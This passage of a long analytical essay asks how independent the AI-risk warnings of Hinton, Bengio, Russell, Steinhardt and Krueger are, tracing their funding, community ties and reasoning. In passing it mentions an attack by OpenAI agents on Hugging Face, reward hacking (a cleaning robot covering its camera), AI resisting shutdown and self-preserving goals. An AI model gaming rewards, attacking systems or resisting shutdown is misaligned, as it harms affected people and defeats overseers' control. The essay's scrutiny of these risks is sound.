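Since 2023 Hinton has increasingly given his warnings alongside others. He signed the extinction statement of May 2023, and that October he and 23 other experts called on AI companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. On 16 September 2026 he briefed members of Congress at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed two other speakers, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a former Open Philanthropy employee who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Only one Republican came. According to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), there was no transcript or sworn testimony because this was a briefing, not a formal hearing.

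Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards. He described the Hugging Face attack as a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI was now designing better AI. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) also quotes him saying that forecasts of superintelligence have shrunk from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that "a lot of the researchers" now think it is only a few years away. In 2023 he had attributed his shorter estimate to his own experiments and to what he saw chatbots do. This time he cited other people's forecasts, and some of those people may have shortened theirs partly because of him.

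Twelve days later he and 21 others published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026). An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research until years of progress take months or less. They asked governments to put auditors inside the leading companies and to prepare ways to slow the process down. His co-authors included Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They all wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, and they named human extinction as the extreme case.

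The journalist 董 explains in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that the central calculation depends on r, the return to research effort. If r is above 1, each round of improvements adds enough research capacity to make the next round come faster. Chan and colleagues cite historical data from three areas of AI research that put r at roughly 1.2 to 1.9. If AI did all the research and r stayed in that range, progress could be ten times faster after about a year and a half. Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that Chan and colleagues consider this far from certain. Computing power could run short, for example, or large training runs could take too long.

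The 22 signatures are much weaker evidence than 22 separate opinions would be. The authors worked on one text and rely on the same figures, such as Anthropic's report that the share of its research work done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. The professors among them can't easily check that number. If it is misleading, it misleads all of them at once, like the faulty pregnancy test in Dietrich and Spiekermann's example. Selection also weakens the evidence. LeCun took no part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, and a list of signatures doesn't show who else declined or was never asked.

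Some of the paper's authors also have ties to the networks. One of them, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, wrote a well-known defence of longtermism with William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which lists the paper among its publications, began inside Bostrom's institute.

Hinton's signature was predictable from what he had been saying since 2023, so it adds little information. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, may be a more informative signatory. In the late 2000s he convened a meeting of AI researchers to discuss, among other things, an intelligence explosion. He thought the idea worth investigating, but most participants were sceptical and decided that nearer problems deserved their attention. His signature in 2026 suggests that he, at least, now considers the possibility urgent.

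Clune called Hinton's 2023 warning a "thunderclap" that opened other scientists' eyes, so a professor who first spoke up that summer may have been following Hinton. But Duvenaud had already been working on AI safety for about two years, and had worried that people would take him for "some sort of end-of-the-world street-corner guy". For someone like him, Hinton's announcement made an existing opinion safer to express. Such an opinion could still be independent evidence, even if the public heard it only after Hinton had spoken.

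## Yoshua Bengio's turn to AI safety and what he had heard before it

Yoshua Bengio spoke out about the dangers of AI in March 2023, a few weeks before Hinton left Google. In August he told Time that the two of them had reached much the same conclusion "without talking to each other". If so, two of the three men who shared the 2018 Turing Award came to warn of the dangers separately. But by March 2023 Bengio had been hearing about AI risk for roughly ten years, partly from one of his own students, and his laboratory had accepted a grant from the networks' largest funder. The networks could therefore have influenced his view considerably even if Hinton did not.

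Bengio's fullest account of his turn to AI safety is an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote it after a BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He wrote that he had never said so, and that he had been trying to describe how hard it was to ask whether the research he had built his identity around was good for humanity.

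### From inattention to alarm

For most of a career that began in 1986, Bengio treated his research as pure science. He hoped a few simple principles might explain intelligence, as the laws of physics explain motion. He didn't think about misuse because his results seemed far from human abilities. When industry took up deep learning in the 2010s, he began to think about its effects on society. He thought mainly about the good it could do in medicine and climate research, but also about discrimination and autonomous weapons. He paid little attention to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

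In 2019 Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell about the danger of machines whose goals differ from what people intend. Bengio wrote that he understood the argument intellectually but had not digested what it meant for his own career. He still thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and that society would benefit greatly long before then. He also thought human-level systems would probably work quite differently from current ones, so safety measures for them seemed hard to design. He was glad that some people studied the problem, and he carried on with his own work.

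When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. Those he found suggested that it was still poor at what he calls system 2 abilities, meaning deliberate reasoning as opposed to intuition. Within a month or two, though, he was more impressed by its command of language than reassured by its mistakes. Its successor GPT-4 was visibly better at reasoning, and he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the computing power, the length of training and the data.

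Bengio took this seriously partly because he had been working for over two years on a new way to train large networks that might give them the reasoning they lacked. If existing methods had already come this far, and a method like his could add the missing reasoning, human-level AI might be close. He cut his estimate from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. He gave the new range 95% confidence in June 2023 and 90% in August. Both figures seem too high for someone who had just found his previous range badly wrong.

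Bengio's concern grew over the winter and spring. He signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he began to read more about AI safety. He concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. In July he testified before a Senate subcommittee. Most of his reading about safety seems to have come after he changed his mind about how soon powerful AI would arrive.

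### Looking the other way

Bengio attributes part of the delay to psychology. To accept the risk, he had to question the value of his work and his image of himself as someone who did good. He thinks people in that position tend to dismiss the thought or settle for a reassuring argument, and he says that before 2023 he was "somehow looking the other way". He told Time that the experience was like learning you have been building a bomb after a lifetime of thinking you had acted well. He often thought about his 20-month-old grandson, and some days he wished he could go back to not thinking about the risk.

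This account is believable, partly because it doesn't flatter him. It also means that his earlier calm is weaker evidence against the argument, because he had spent ten years avoiding it rather than testing and rejecting it.

But a man who now thinks he was wrong may remember as avoidance what was really a judgement. At the time, Bengio gave reasons.

### What Bengio had heard before ChatGPT

In June 2023, two months before the essay, Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in the topic "for about a decade", which is hard to reconcile with years of inattention. The same passage also covers discrimination and the concentration of power, so he may have meant the harms of AI in general. In an interview that autumn for Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he said he had first encountered the idea of existential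 risk from AI about ten years earlier and "didn't really pay too much attention".

Bengio named David Krueger, who was already very concerned about AI when Bengio supervised his master's degree. Krueger described the same contact years before anyone had a reason to reconstruct it, in a comment on the LessWrong post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (V_V, 2016). He wrote that he had talked to Bengio about the issue several times and that Bengio "has moved".

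In early 2015, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) reported that none of the researchers it interviewed, including Bengio and LeCun, feared the sudden arrival of superintelligence. A year later Bengio told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that runaway self-improvement was not how AI worked. He said that machines improved slowly, by learning from millions of examples, and were still so stupid that he used to think "artificial stupidity" would be a better name for the field. He agreed that people ought to discuss the long-term consequences, but he worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. So by January 2016 he had heard the argument about runaway self-improvement and had a technical reason for setting it aside.

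Bengio came into much closer contact with the networks in January 2017, when he spoke at a conference at Asilomar in California. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, organised the conference. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn among the sponsors. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, MacAskill, Christiano and Steinhardt all attended. Afterwards Bengio told Conn in *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (2017) that the discussions of safety had left "a strong impression" on him and that Russell's proposals were inspiring. He agreed that he had thought less about AI safety before, and said the people who worked on it were "not a community I really knew before".

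Bengio signed the principles that came out of the conference but had a reservation about one of them. It called for AI systems whose goals "can be assured" to match human values, and he thought "assured" was too strong because complete alignment might be impossible. He already doubted that anyone could guarantee control, though he didn't sound alarmed.

Six months later Open Philanthropy recommended a four-year grant of $2.4 million to his institute, now called Mila, for research on AI safety. Of this, $1.6 million was for Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal. According to *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), published by Open Philanthropy, the funder's staff had talked to Bengio and several of his students and found "significant overlap" between his perspective and their own. The staff hoped to draw talented students into the field, and they wanted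 Bengio's students to be free to talk to other safety researchers about what to work on.

The money is unlikely to have bought Bengio's opinion. Open Philanthropy considered the institute fairly well funded already and gave him the full $400,000 a year that he said he could use. Its staff chose him partly because his views had already moved towards theirs, so some of their agreement came before the grant. For more than five years after the award, he still thought existential risk belonged to the distant future. The grant probably influenced him more by keeping him in contact with the subject, through students and colleagues whose work it supported.

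LessWrong readers discussed the award in *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*. One remembered Bengio as "pretty dismissive" at a conference three years earlier and credited the Asilomar meeting with the change. Another wrote that Krueger ran meetups on AI safety at the institute and had played a significant part in getting Bengio interested. The commenters were pleased to have gained a famous ally, so their accounts of what changed his mind are weak evidence, but they fit what Bengio and Krueger have each said.

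Bengio was still not convinced that the danger was close. In *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he told Ford that "we are far from human-level AI". In January 2019 he sat on a panel with Bostrom at the institute's next conference. Lifeboat Foundation's *Possible Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* is a recording of that panel. Later that year he helped moderate a Facebook argument between Russell and LeCun over whether almost any goal would lead a capable machine to protect itself and seek power. A LessWrong post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the exchange and praises his moderating.

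Bengio describes only one part of this history in his 2023 essay, Russell's book, though he thanks Krueger at the end. He was writing about his feelings and had no obligation to list conferences and grants, but anyone who relied on the essay alone would badly underestimate how often he had heard the argument.

### Stuart Russell, who came earlier

Russell is a useful addition to Hinton and Bengio because his concern can't have come from ChatGPT. He was already an eminent computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook when he attended a Future of Life Institute meeting in Puerto Rico in 2015. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, who was also there, recalled at a Carnegie Council (2018) event that the organisers were particularly concerned about existential risk and the future of work. By 2017 Russell was on the organising committee for Asilomar, where he also presented research, funded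 by one of the institute's grants, on how machines could learn human values. His attendance in 2015 shows that he was taking AI risk seriously nearly eight years before language models alarmed Bengio, but it doesn't show who or what persuaded him. He is less useful as a check on the networks' influence, since he was working closely with people in them by 2017.

### What ChatGPT changed

Bengio's alarm is mostly an expert's reading of new evidence if ChatGPT alone changed his mind, but it is partly the AI safety networks' argument if he finally accepted what he had been hearing since about 2013. His own account combines the two. He told Obsolete that after reading Russell he began to see that making AI safe was not so easy, and that when he changed his estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, it was "one plus one equals two".

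His FAQ contains a formula that makes the sum clearer. He asked readers to estimate the probability of four events, assuming no relevant new regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone's instructions will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
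- D: even if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. Bengio left readers to choose the numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts A at 10%, B at 20%, C at 50% and D at 80%. The risk is then 1.2%. If a new chatbot leads them to raise A to 60%, the risk rises to 7.2%. But someone who puts both B and C at zero gets a risk of zero, however soon the machines arrive.

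ChatGPT mainly changed Bengio's estimate of A, which concerns his own subject. It also changed his estimate of B, because he saw how easily someone could turn a harmless language model to a harmful purpose with new instructions or a little extra training. He could learn less from it about C, which depends on how a superhuman system would pursue its goals. He had learned the argument for C from Russell, and he studied it further in the AI safety literature in 2023. He named Russell and Andrew Critch, who had been affiliated with Yudkowsky's institute, among those who commented on a draft of the FAQ.

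LeCun is a helpful comparison because he had heard the same case. He also spoke at Asilomar in 2017, and he argued with Russell directly in 2019. Bengio (2023) reports in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that LeCun also shortened his estimate after the new language models, to between a few years and a couple of decades. If this secondhand report is accurate, LeCun had heard the arguments and seen the new evidence and still wasn't alarmed. The main difference between them is that Bengio had come to think control would be hard.

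The record therefore better supports the view that new evidence made an old argument urgent for Bengio than the view that ChatGPT alone changed his mind. A standard he set in 2016 also supports this. He told Knight that he would say a machine understood language when it could read a paragraph and answer any question about it reasonably, as a person would, and that this was still far off. By 2023 he could try something close to that test himself. He had named the evidence that would impress him long before he saw it, so it is hard to argue that he talked himself into being impressed.

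His view on timing is therefore largely his own and deserves weight as expert opinion. It isn't fully separate from Hinton's, because both men were reacting to the same chatbots. Bengio also adopted Hinton's point that digital copies can pool what they learn, and credited him in both the testimony and the essay. The day after Hinton's departure made the front page, Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns but more optimistic by temperament (carried by Fortune, 2023).

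Bengio relies much more on others for his views about control. He heard the argument for years without acting on it, and he wrote the FAQ as a dialogue with a sceptic because he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry", so he is not a blind follower. But he was checking a claim about machines that nobody has built, with help from people who already believed it. An outsider who has already counted Russell's opinion on that claim should count Bengio's as partly new evidence.

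### Why experts disagree, and Yann LeCun's case

Bengio finds it strange that intelligent colleagues with similar values disagree so much about the risk. He suspects that confirmation bias and self-interest affect both sides, himself included. He compares the experts to machine-learning models that fit the same data equally well but give very different answers where data are sparse. Nobody has experience of machines smarter than people, so existing data can't show which experts are right.

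His other explanation is that scientists disagree about what it means to be cautious. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction about a 10% chance and thought it conservative to play the possibility down, while Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume that it would happen and prepare. They could have agreed on every probability and still given the public opposite advice. This explains some of the quarrel over AI, but LeCun and Bengio disagree about more than what caution means.

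*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article by LeCun and a co-author, argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. In their account, that urge comes from a survival instinct that humans evolved. AI systems did not evolve, so even a superhuman one would have no such urge unless someone gave it one. LeCun also expects designers to build in safeguards and correct bad behaviour when they see it, so they wouldn't need to specify human values perfectly at the start.

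In 2019 LeCun thought the debate was premature. Until someone has some idea of how to design an autonomous system of real intelligence, he said, "we are arguing about the sex of angels" (quoted in The Next Web, *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots*, 2019). Bengio once agreed. One of the imagined sceptics in the FAQ asks whether anyone could have written airline safety rules before the Wright brothers flew, and Bengio replies, "I used to think exactly like this." He changed his mind because he thought ChatGPT was well past the Wright brothers' stage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and it is hard to see how LeCun could repeat his remark after that.

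His argument about drives is harder to answer. Russell gave the reply familiar from Bostrom, that a machine needs only a goal, not a survival instinct, to resist being switched off. Bengio gave the Senate the same reply in his own words. He compared setting a goal to drafting a contract. No contract covers every circumstance, so the other party can follow its wording while defeating its purpose. Lawyers tend to close a loophole only after someone has used it.

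LeCun could accept all of that and say that engineers will close the loopholes as they appear. The two would then disagree about whether the early failures will be small enough to learn from. Bengio doubts they will, because a sufficiently capable system might do irreparable harm before anyone could correct it, and he thinks people may get only a few chances with superhuman AI. The history of most other technologies supports LeCun, but Bengio answers that no other technology was smarter than the people repairing it. Neither man can settle this from his knowledge of neural networks, so LeCun's dissent deserves about as much weight here as Bengio's agreement.

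Bengio also argues that even if LeCun's main premise is right, and AI systems acquire dangerous drives only when people build them in, some people would do so. He told Obsolete that a small minority want AI to be independent of humanity and to have its own interests, and that nobody needs the complicated arguments about alignment to see the danger in that. This argument draws less on Russell, but it depends on a judgement about people, a subject in which Bengio has no special expertise.

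LeCun has not changed his mind. He was still making the argument about drives in 2023, and he did not join Hinton and Bengio's September 2026 paper.

### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero in 2025, so its donors cannot explain a change of mind in 2023. But the ties between his institute, Mila, and the networks' main funder, Open Philanthropy, go back further. After its first grant, Open Philanthropy recommended another $2 million over two years for AI safety research at Mila, and $50,000 for a workshop there on human-level AI, led by Steinhardt. It also supported a project on AI consciousness at Mila in collaboration with Bostrom's institute. The Canadian and German governments have now promised LawZero far larger sums, so Bengio no longer needs the networks' money to continue.

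*AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reported in January that Bengio's latest research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". It counts in his favour that he can still become less worried. But the research that reassures him is his own, and in 2023 he explained well why a scientist might want to believe that his work was doing good.

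## Jacob Steinhardt's entry as an undergraduate

Hinton and Bengio had worked on neural networks for decades before they became alarmed about AI. Jacob Steinhardt began to take the danger seriously as an undergraduate at MIT, and it was one of his reasons for studying machine learning. He told the story on Imbue's podcast for AI researchers (*Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, June 2021).

Steinhardt started at MIT planning to become a mathematics professor and work on graph theory. After his first year, he spent a summer doing combinatorics in a research programme for undergraduates. He enjoyed it but couldn't see what impact it would have, and many of the other students were more socially conscious than he was. He then tried economics, biology, cognitive science and robotics. He thought cognitive science and robotics both needed better foundations, and that those foundations lay in machine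 learning.

His other reason was AI's likely importance. By 2011 he thought it would have a huge impact within 50 or 100 years, because anything smarter than humans would be a very big deal. He had read arguments that it could be very risky, and heard others that it would be one of the best technologies ever. He "wasn't really sure what to think", but he wanted to find out. AI seemed worth working on whichever side was right.

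When Steinhardt described this decision to Imbue, he didn't say whose arguments he had read, so it is unclear whether he found them through LessWrong, a book or a friend. He was posting essays on LessWrong by 2012, and his account there, jsteinhardt, was still active in March 2025. His posts fit the common explanation of how younger professors came to the subject, but they don't show what he was reading in 2011.

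Steinhardt's concern in 2011, whatever its source, came more than ten years before the chatbots that moved Hinton and Bengio, so it can't share the flaws of that evidence. But he had little technical knowledge at the time to test the arguments with. His agreement is worth more than any other bright student's only if he tested the arguments later.

### A quarrel about statistics

Many rationalists regard Bayesian reasoning as the ideal way to think. A Bayesian starts from prior probabilities, updates them with Bayes' rule and takes the action with the best expected result. In *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists* (2012), Steinhardt defended the rival frequentist school on the rationalists' forum. Frequentist decision theory, as he described it, uses no prior and looks for the method that performs best in the worst case.

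One of his examples is a game with a hidden number between 1 and N. A player can pass and score nothing, or guess a number, losing a point if it is the hidden number and winning a point otherwise. A player who plans for the worst case always passes. A Bayesian who thinks all the numbers are equally likely always guesses, and expects to win (N − 2)/N of a point, which is 0.8 if N is 10.

The Bayesian does better there but can do terribly in rock-paper-scissors. If he builds a model of his opponent and plays the best reply to it, an opponent who can run the same model will beat him every time. Multiplicative weights, a frequentist method, holds up against any opponent, even one with more computing power and a copy of the player's code. Steinhardt concluded that Bayesian methods are better when there is a good prior and average performance is enough, and frequentist methods are better when a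 guarantee is necessary. He wanted researchers to develop a framework that could handle unknown priors, adversaries and limited computing power.

Some readers made good objections. One pointed out that in the worst possible world everyone dies whatever anyone does, so planning only for that world gives no reason to try. In a reply that appears to be his, Steinhardt agreed. He also said that an AI would most likely need Bayesian ideas somewhere, and promised to sketch a design for a safe AI from ideas Paul Christiano was developing. So he seems to have been following Christiano's work on safe AI years before they wrote a paper together. Another commenter recalled arguing with him at "the July minicamp", probably one of the short rationality workshops the community ran at the time.

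A third reader reasoned that preventing an AI disaster requires worst-case guarantees, which would make Bayesian methods unsuitable. The reader then decided that this argument must be wrong because Yudkowsky was so keen on Bayesian methods, deferring to him as followers defer to the guru in Goldman's example. Steinhardt had opened the essay by warning new students that they would soon hold strong opinions about statistics, "suspiciously similar to those of the people around you".

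The essay is good evidence that he could resist a view popular in his own circle. It is weaker evidence about AI risk, because he did not question whether advanced AI might be dangerous.

### A member's complaints about effective altruism

Steinhardt published *Another Critique of Effective Altruism* (2014) because he thought a recent critique by Ben Kuhn had missed the movement's most serious faults. He hoped to make its members uncomfortable.

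He thought they favoured safe and obvious careers, especially earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in finance or software and donating much of the salary. Start-ups and academia might do more good, he wrote, though he admitted his praise of academia might be self-serving. He also accused them of repeating numbers they didn't understand. In 2009 Peter Singer said $200 could save a life, and many people repeated it. By 2011 the figure had turned out to be completely wrong, and later estimates went as high as $1,600.

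Steinhardt complained that when someone challenged a bold claim, effective altruists tended to answer that estimation was the best anyone could do, when they could have read about the subject. His own career meets that standard rather well, since he came across a bold claim about AI and went to graduate school to study it.

He also worried that effective altruists relied too heavily on numbers and missed things that are hard to count, such as an organisation's competence. He thought that even if they did less good than ordinary donors, they would probably still look better by their own measures, and that a "small and insular" community was especially prone to this mistake. One reader replied that he had misdescribed the movement, saying that the careers group 80,000 Hours had never claimed earning to give was usually the best option and that it made sense for busy donors to leave the research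 to GiveWell. Another defended numerical estimates because they expose assumptions to criticism.

Steinhardt wrote as "we", so he counted himself as a member. An insider who publicly criticises his own side is more likely than most to speak up if he finds a flaw in its case about AI. But Steinhardt risked little with this criticism. The first reader to reply said he was glad to see more of it, and by August 2015 Open Philanthropy had made Steinhardt a science adviser. He also didn't mention AI, and disagreeing with fellow members about careers in finance is much easier than telling them that their most distinctive cause rests on a mistake.

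### Why values are harder to learn than facts

Steinhardt wrote about AI risk itself in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), which he intended for other AI researchers. He was therefore writing publicly about global catastrophe by 2015.

Steinhardt thought that AI deserves as much care as engineers give to a bridge, and that machine learning fell well short of that standard. Its models were opaque and fragile. For example, one program that picked out names in text was 92% accurate on one dataset but only 58% on another that looked much the same.

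He then tentatively concluded that AI deserves more care than a bridge. He considered only harms that could affect a large part of the world's population, including cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, sudden mass unemployment, systems too opaque for people to control, and a powerful AI that pursues too narrow a goal. He thought each was unlikely, but the total risk could still be large (with five independent risks of 2% each, the chance that at least one occurs is almost 10%). He still expected AI to be good for humanity on balance, and he didn't think machines that outperform people at everything would arrive soon.

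The essay explains how a capable AI could end up with bad goals. Machine learning makes it easy for a system to acquire knowledge but hard for it to acquire values, a difference he considered fundamental. Failed predictions can reveal a system's false beliefs, but a system with the wrong values may predict everything correctly and never get a sign that anything is wrong. People can't simply give it the right values, because they are often mistaken about their own and don't always act on them.

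Steinhardt told Imbue in 2021 that he began with the argument that AI will be hard to direct because what humans want is complicated. He decided that this argument fails because the world is complicated too, and a machine can learn about both from data. He thought the difficulty arises in new situations, where the machine can always collect fresh observations of the world but people may not be able to give it much feedback on what they want, particularly if it is smarter than they are or acts very fast.

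Steinhardt found a gap in a familiar argument that AI is dangerous and filled it with a point about how learning systems behave on unfamiliar data, which is his own subject. This is the best evidence that he did his own checking. His research bears directly on whether people can control machines. Hinton and Bengio learned a lot from their research about how fast machines might improve, but much less about control.

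His argument still has a weakness, because what people value is also a fact about the world, and people have written a great deal about it. By 2021 Steinhardt and his colleagues had tested language models on basic moral judgements, with promising but incomplete results. Current chatbots can describe ordinary moral opinion quite well. But a system that can describe human values may not act on them, and in a truly new situation there may be no human verdict for it to learn from. So a narrower version of the argument still holds, which gives a reason to expect mistakes but doesn't show that they would be catastrophic.

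In the same essay Steinhardt kept some distance from the networks. He declined to endorse the research plans of either Yudkowsky's institute or the Future of Life Institute, though he called both a big step in the right direction. He also rejected the strongest form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with any goal. But of the seven people he thanked for comments on a draft, six had ties to the networks, including Christiano and the Open Philanthropy analyst Luke Muehlhauser. The seventh was Percy Liang, his doctoral adviser at Stanford.

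### From specifications to corrupted data

Steinhardt's first research topic at Stanford came from his interest in cognitive science. He studied what shortcuts a system should take when it has limited time to compute, for example when a translation program has far too many possible sentences to search. Neural networks mostly removed that problem by building each sentence one word at a time, and he now calls the topic "a very poorly chosen topic in terms of timeliness".

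His concern about AI then led him to ask how anyone could specify what a system ought to do. Programmers usually describe software in English, but automatic checking requires a formal description. Steinhardt found that writing one takes an enormous amount of work and may not always be possible. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015), he explained that researchers could verify only simple properties, such as that a number stays within a range, and that attackers could get around even those. In his essay that year, he gave the example of a speech transcriber that might work almost perfectly even though nobody would know how to define formally what it was getting right.

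So he turned to the easier question of when people can rely on a system. The usual answer for a machine-learning model is that they can rely on it when new data resemble its training data. Steinhardt disliked this answer because it is so demanding, and because checking it would require examining the whole range of inputs rather than a single case. He worked for a while on distribution shift, a change in the kind of data a model receives, but he is not sure how successful that work was.

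Steinhardt spent the last two years of his doctorate mainly on corrupted data. He reasoned that teaching machines what people want would require collecting a lot of data from people, and that this data would contain errors. The mathematics he developed to correct such errors also applied to any other kind of corruption, including data from fake accounts that an attacker opens to mislead a system. Statisticians had thought about the problem a lot in the 1980s, but many of their methods did poorly when each data point contained many measurements. Steinhardt was one of several researchers who found methods that worked on such data.

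His most surprising result concerns data that are mostly bad. Suppose two-thirds of a dataset may be fake. The fakes could form two groups, each as believable as the real third, and no method could tell which group is real. But a researcher can train one model on each of the three groups and know that one of the models is right. Steinhardt told Imbue that the practical importance of this result wasn't clear, but he credited the work of those two years with most of what got him an academic job.

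His expertise therefore doesn't depend on what people in the networks think of him. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* lists him as a 2012 fellow, and the reviewers who later accepted his papers could judge the theorems without caring about AI risk. But their approval of the mathematics isn't evidence of whether it will help prevent a catastrophe.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

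In June 2016, while still a doctoral student, Steinhardt was the third of six authors of a paper that gave ordinary machine-learning researchers a list of safety problems to work on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, confined themselves to accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. They used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

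- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it is in the way.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers its camera.
- Scalable oversight: people can't check every decision, so it must learn from limited feedback that it may throw away sweet wrappers but not phones.
- Safe exploration: it should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
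- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Amodei and Olah led the work, and it isn't clear which parts Steinhardt wrote. Scalable oversight and distributional shift are close to what he had written in 2015 about scarce feedback on values and fragile models.

Olah introduced the paper for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, where he called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". He and his coauthors wanted safety research that didn't depend on scenarios about superintelligence. Academics could join this kind of research much more easily, since a professor could study reward hacking without holding any view about extinction. For the same reason, a growing number of papers on these problems is not evidence that more experts expect a catastrophe.

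At least half the paper's authors were close to the networks, although Olah presented it as a collaboration among scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, which sounds like broad agreement. Christiano, who was at Berkeley, was one of these authors, and Open Philanthropy had already listed Amodei and Steinhardt as its scientific advisers.

### Adviser to the funder

Steinhardt advised Open Philanthropy on the future of AI when it was deciding how seriously to take AI risk. In August 2015 he described to Muehlhauser how an attacker might use AI to take over a fleet of self-driving cars and give each car different instructions. The funder may have influenced Steinhardt, but it also learned from him, so treating their judgements as two separate opinions would count part of his twice.

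After his doctorate he took a gap year, spending four months at Open Philanthropy, two months on holiday and six months at OpenAI. He says the time at OpenAI shaped many of his views. When he tried his colleagues' tools for visualising what a network has learned, the pictures were much more meaningful for models trained on a full-sized image collection than for those trained on a small one. This made him keener on large experiments, because effects that appear at large scale are often absent at small scale. He then joined Berkeley as an assistant professor. He also taught at SPARC, a summer programme for gifted school students.

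At Berkeley he became "really obsessed" with measurement. He compared AI to climate change, where careful measurements revealed the problem before heatwaves and fires made it obvious. He and his colleagues gave language models multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and by 2021 he could report that the models were still poor at mathematics and law. It counts in his favour that such tests can prove him wrong about how fast AI is improving, but they are less useful for showing whether people could control a very capable system.

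In 2015, Steinhardt wrote that if people can see how an AI reaches its decisions, they should find it fairly easy to make its effects good. Transluce, which he co-founded in October 2024, continues a line of research he proposed then. One of its tools, Monitor, helps users understand and steer what happens inside a language model. He was Transluce's chief executive in April 2025, according to his biography for the Singapore Conference on AI. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's page *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, he wrote that he cares about existential safety because AI could automate and then surpass almost all human labour in the coming decades. He did not say how he first came to care about it.

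### Did the networks supply the conclusion or the question?

One reading of this history is that Steinhardt got his conclusion from the networks and spent ten years finding technical reasons for it. He came across the arguments as a student, was active on LessWrong soon afterwards, showed his drafts to people in the networks and worked for their main funder. After those ten years he still thought the problem was serious.

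On the other reading, he got at most a question from the networks, and he examined it with skills he had acquired elsewhere. He says he was undecided in 2011. He later rejected one argument for the danger and part of another, and put forward a better one based on his own field. He also disagreed with rationalists and effective altruists in front of them.

The second reading seems more likely, but not overwhelmingly so. The claim that he began undecided relies on his own memory ten years later. He had no obvious reason to distort it, since he was speaking more than a year before FTX collapsed and ties to effective altruism became embarrassing. A harder problem is that his concern remained after his reasons for it changed. This could happen to an honest investigator whose conclusion survived the failure of one argument, but also to someone attached to the conclusion who looked for a new argument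 when the old one failed.

Documents from the time could help to decide between the two readings. A graduate school application or an email from 2011 would support his account if it described AI as an open question, and the first reading if it described a mission to prevent catastrophe. It would also help to know how likely he thought a catastrophe was before and after he decided that the argument from complicated values had failed. If he was really testing the case, he should have become less worried, at least until he found another argument.

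The most useful evidence would be how many other students read the same arguments around 2011, learned machine learning to a similar standard, and decided that the danger was exaggerated. There must have been some, but many of them would have had no reason to write about it, and Open Philanthropy would have had less reason to hire them. Steinhardt's agreement would be good evidence that the argument stands up to expert scrutiny if there were only a few such students, but if there were many, people would be hearing about him because he stayed worried.

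## David Krueger's choice of deep learning because of extinction risk

Steinhardt says he was undecided about the dangers of AI when he took up machine learning, but David Krueger writes on the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* page that he "got into AI because I was worried" about its effects on society, and about existential risk in particular. As far as he knows, he was the second person to enter the field largely for fear of human extinction, after Owain Evans, who later supervised him as an intern.

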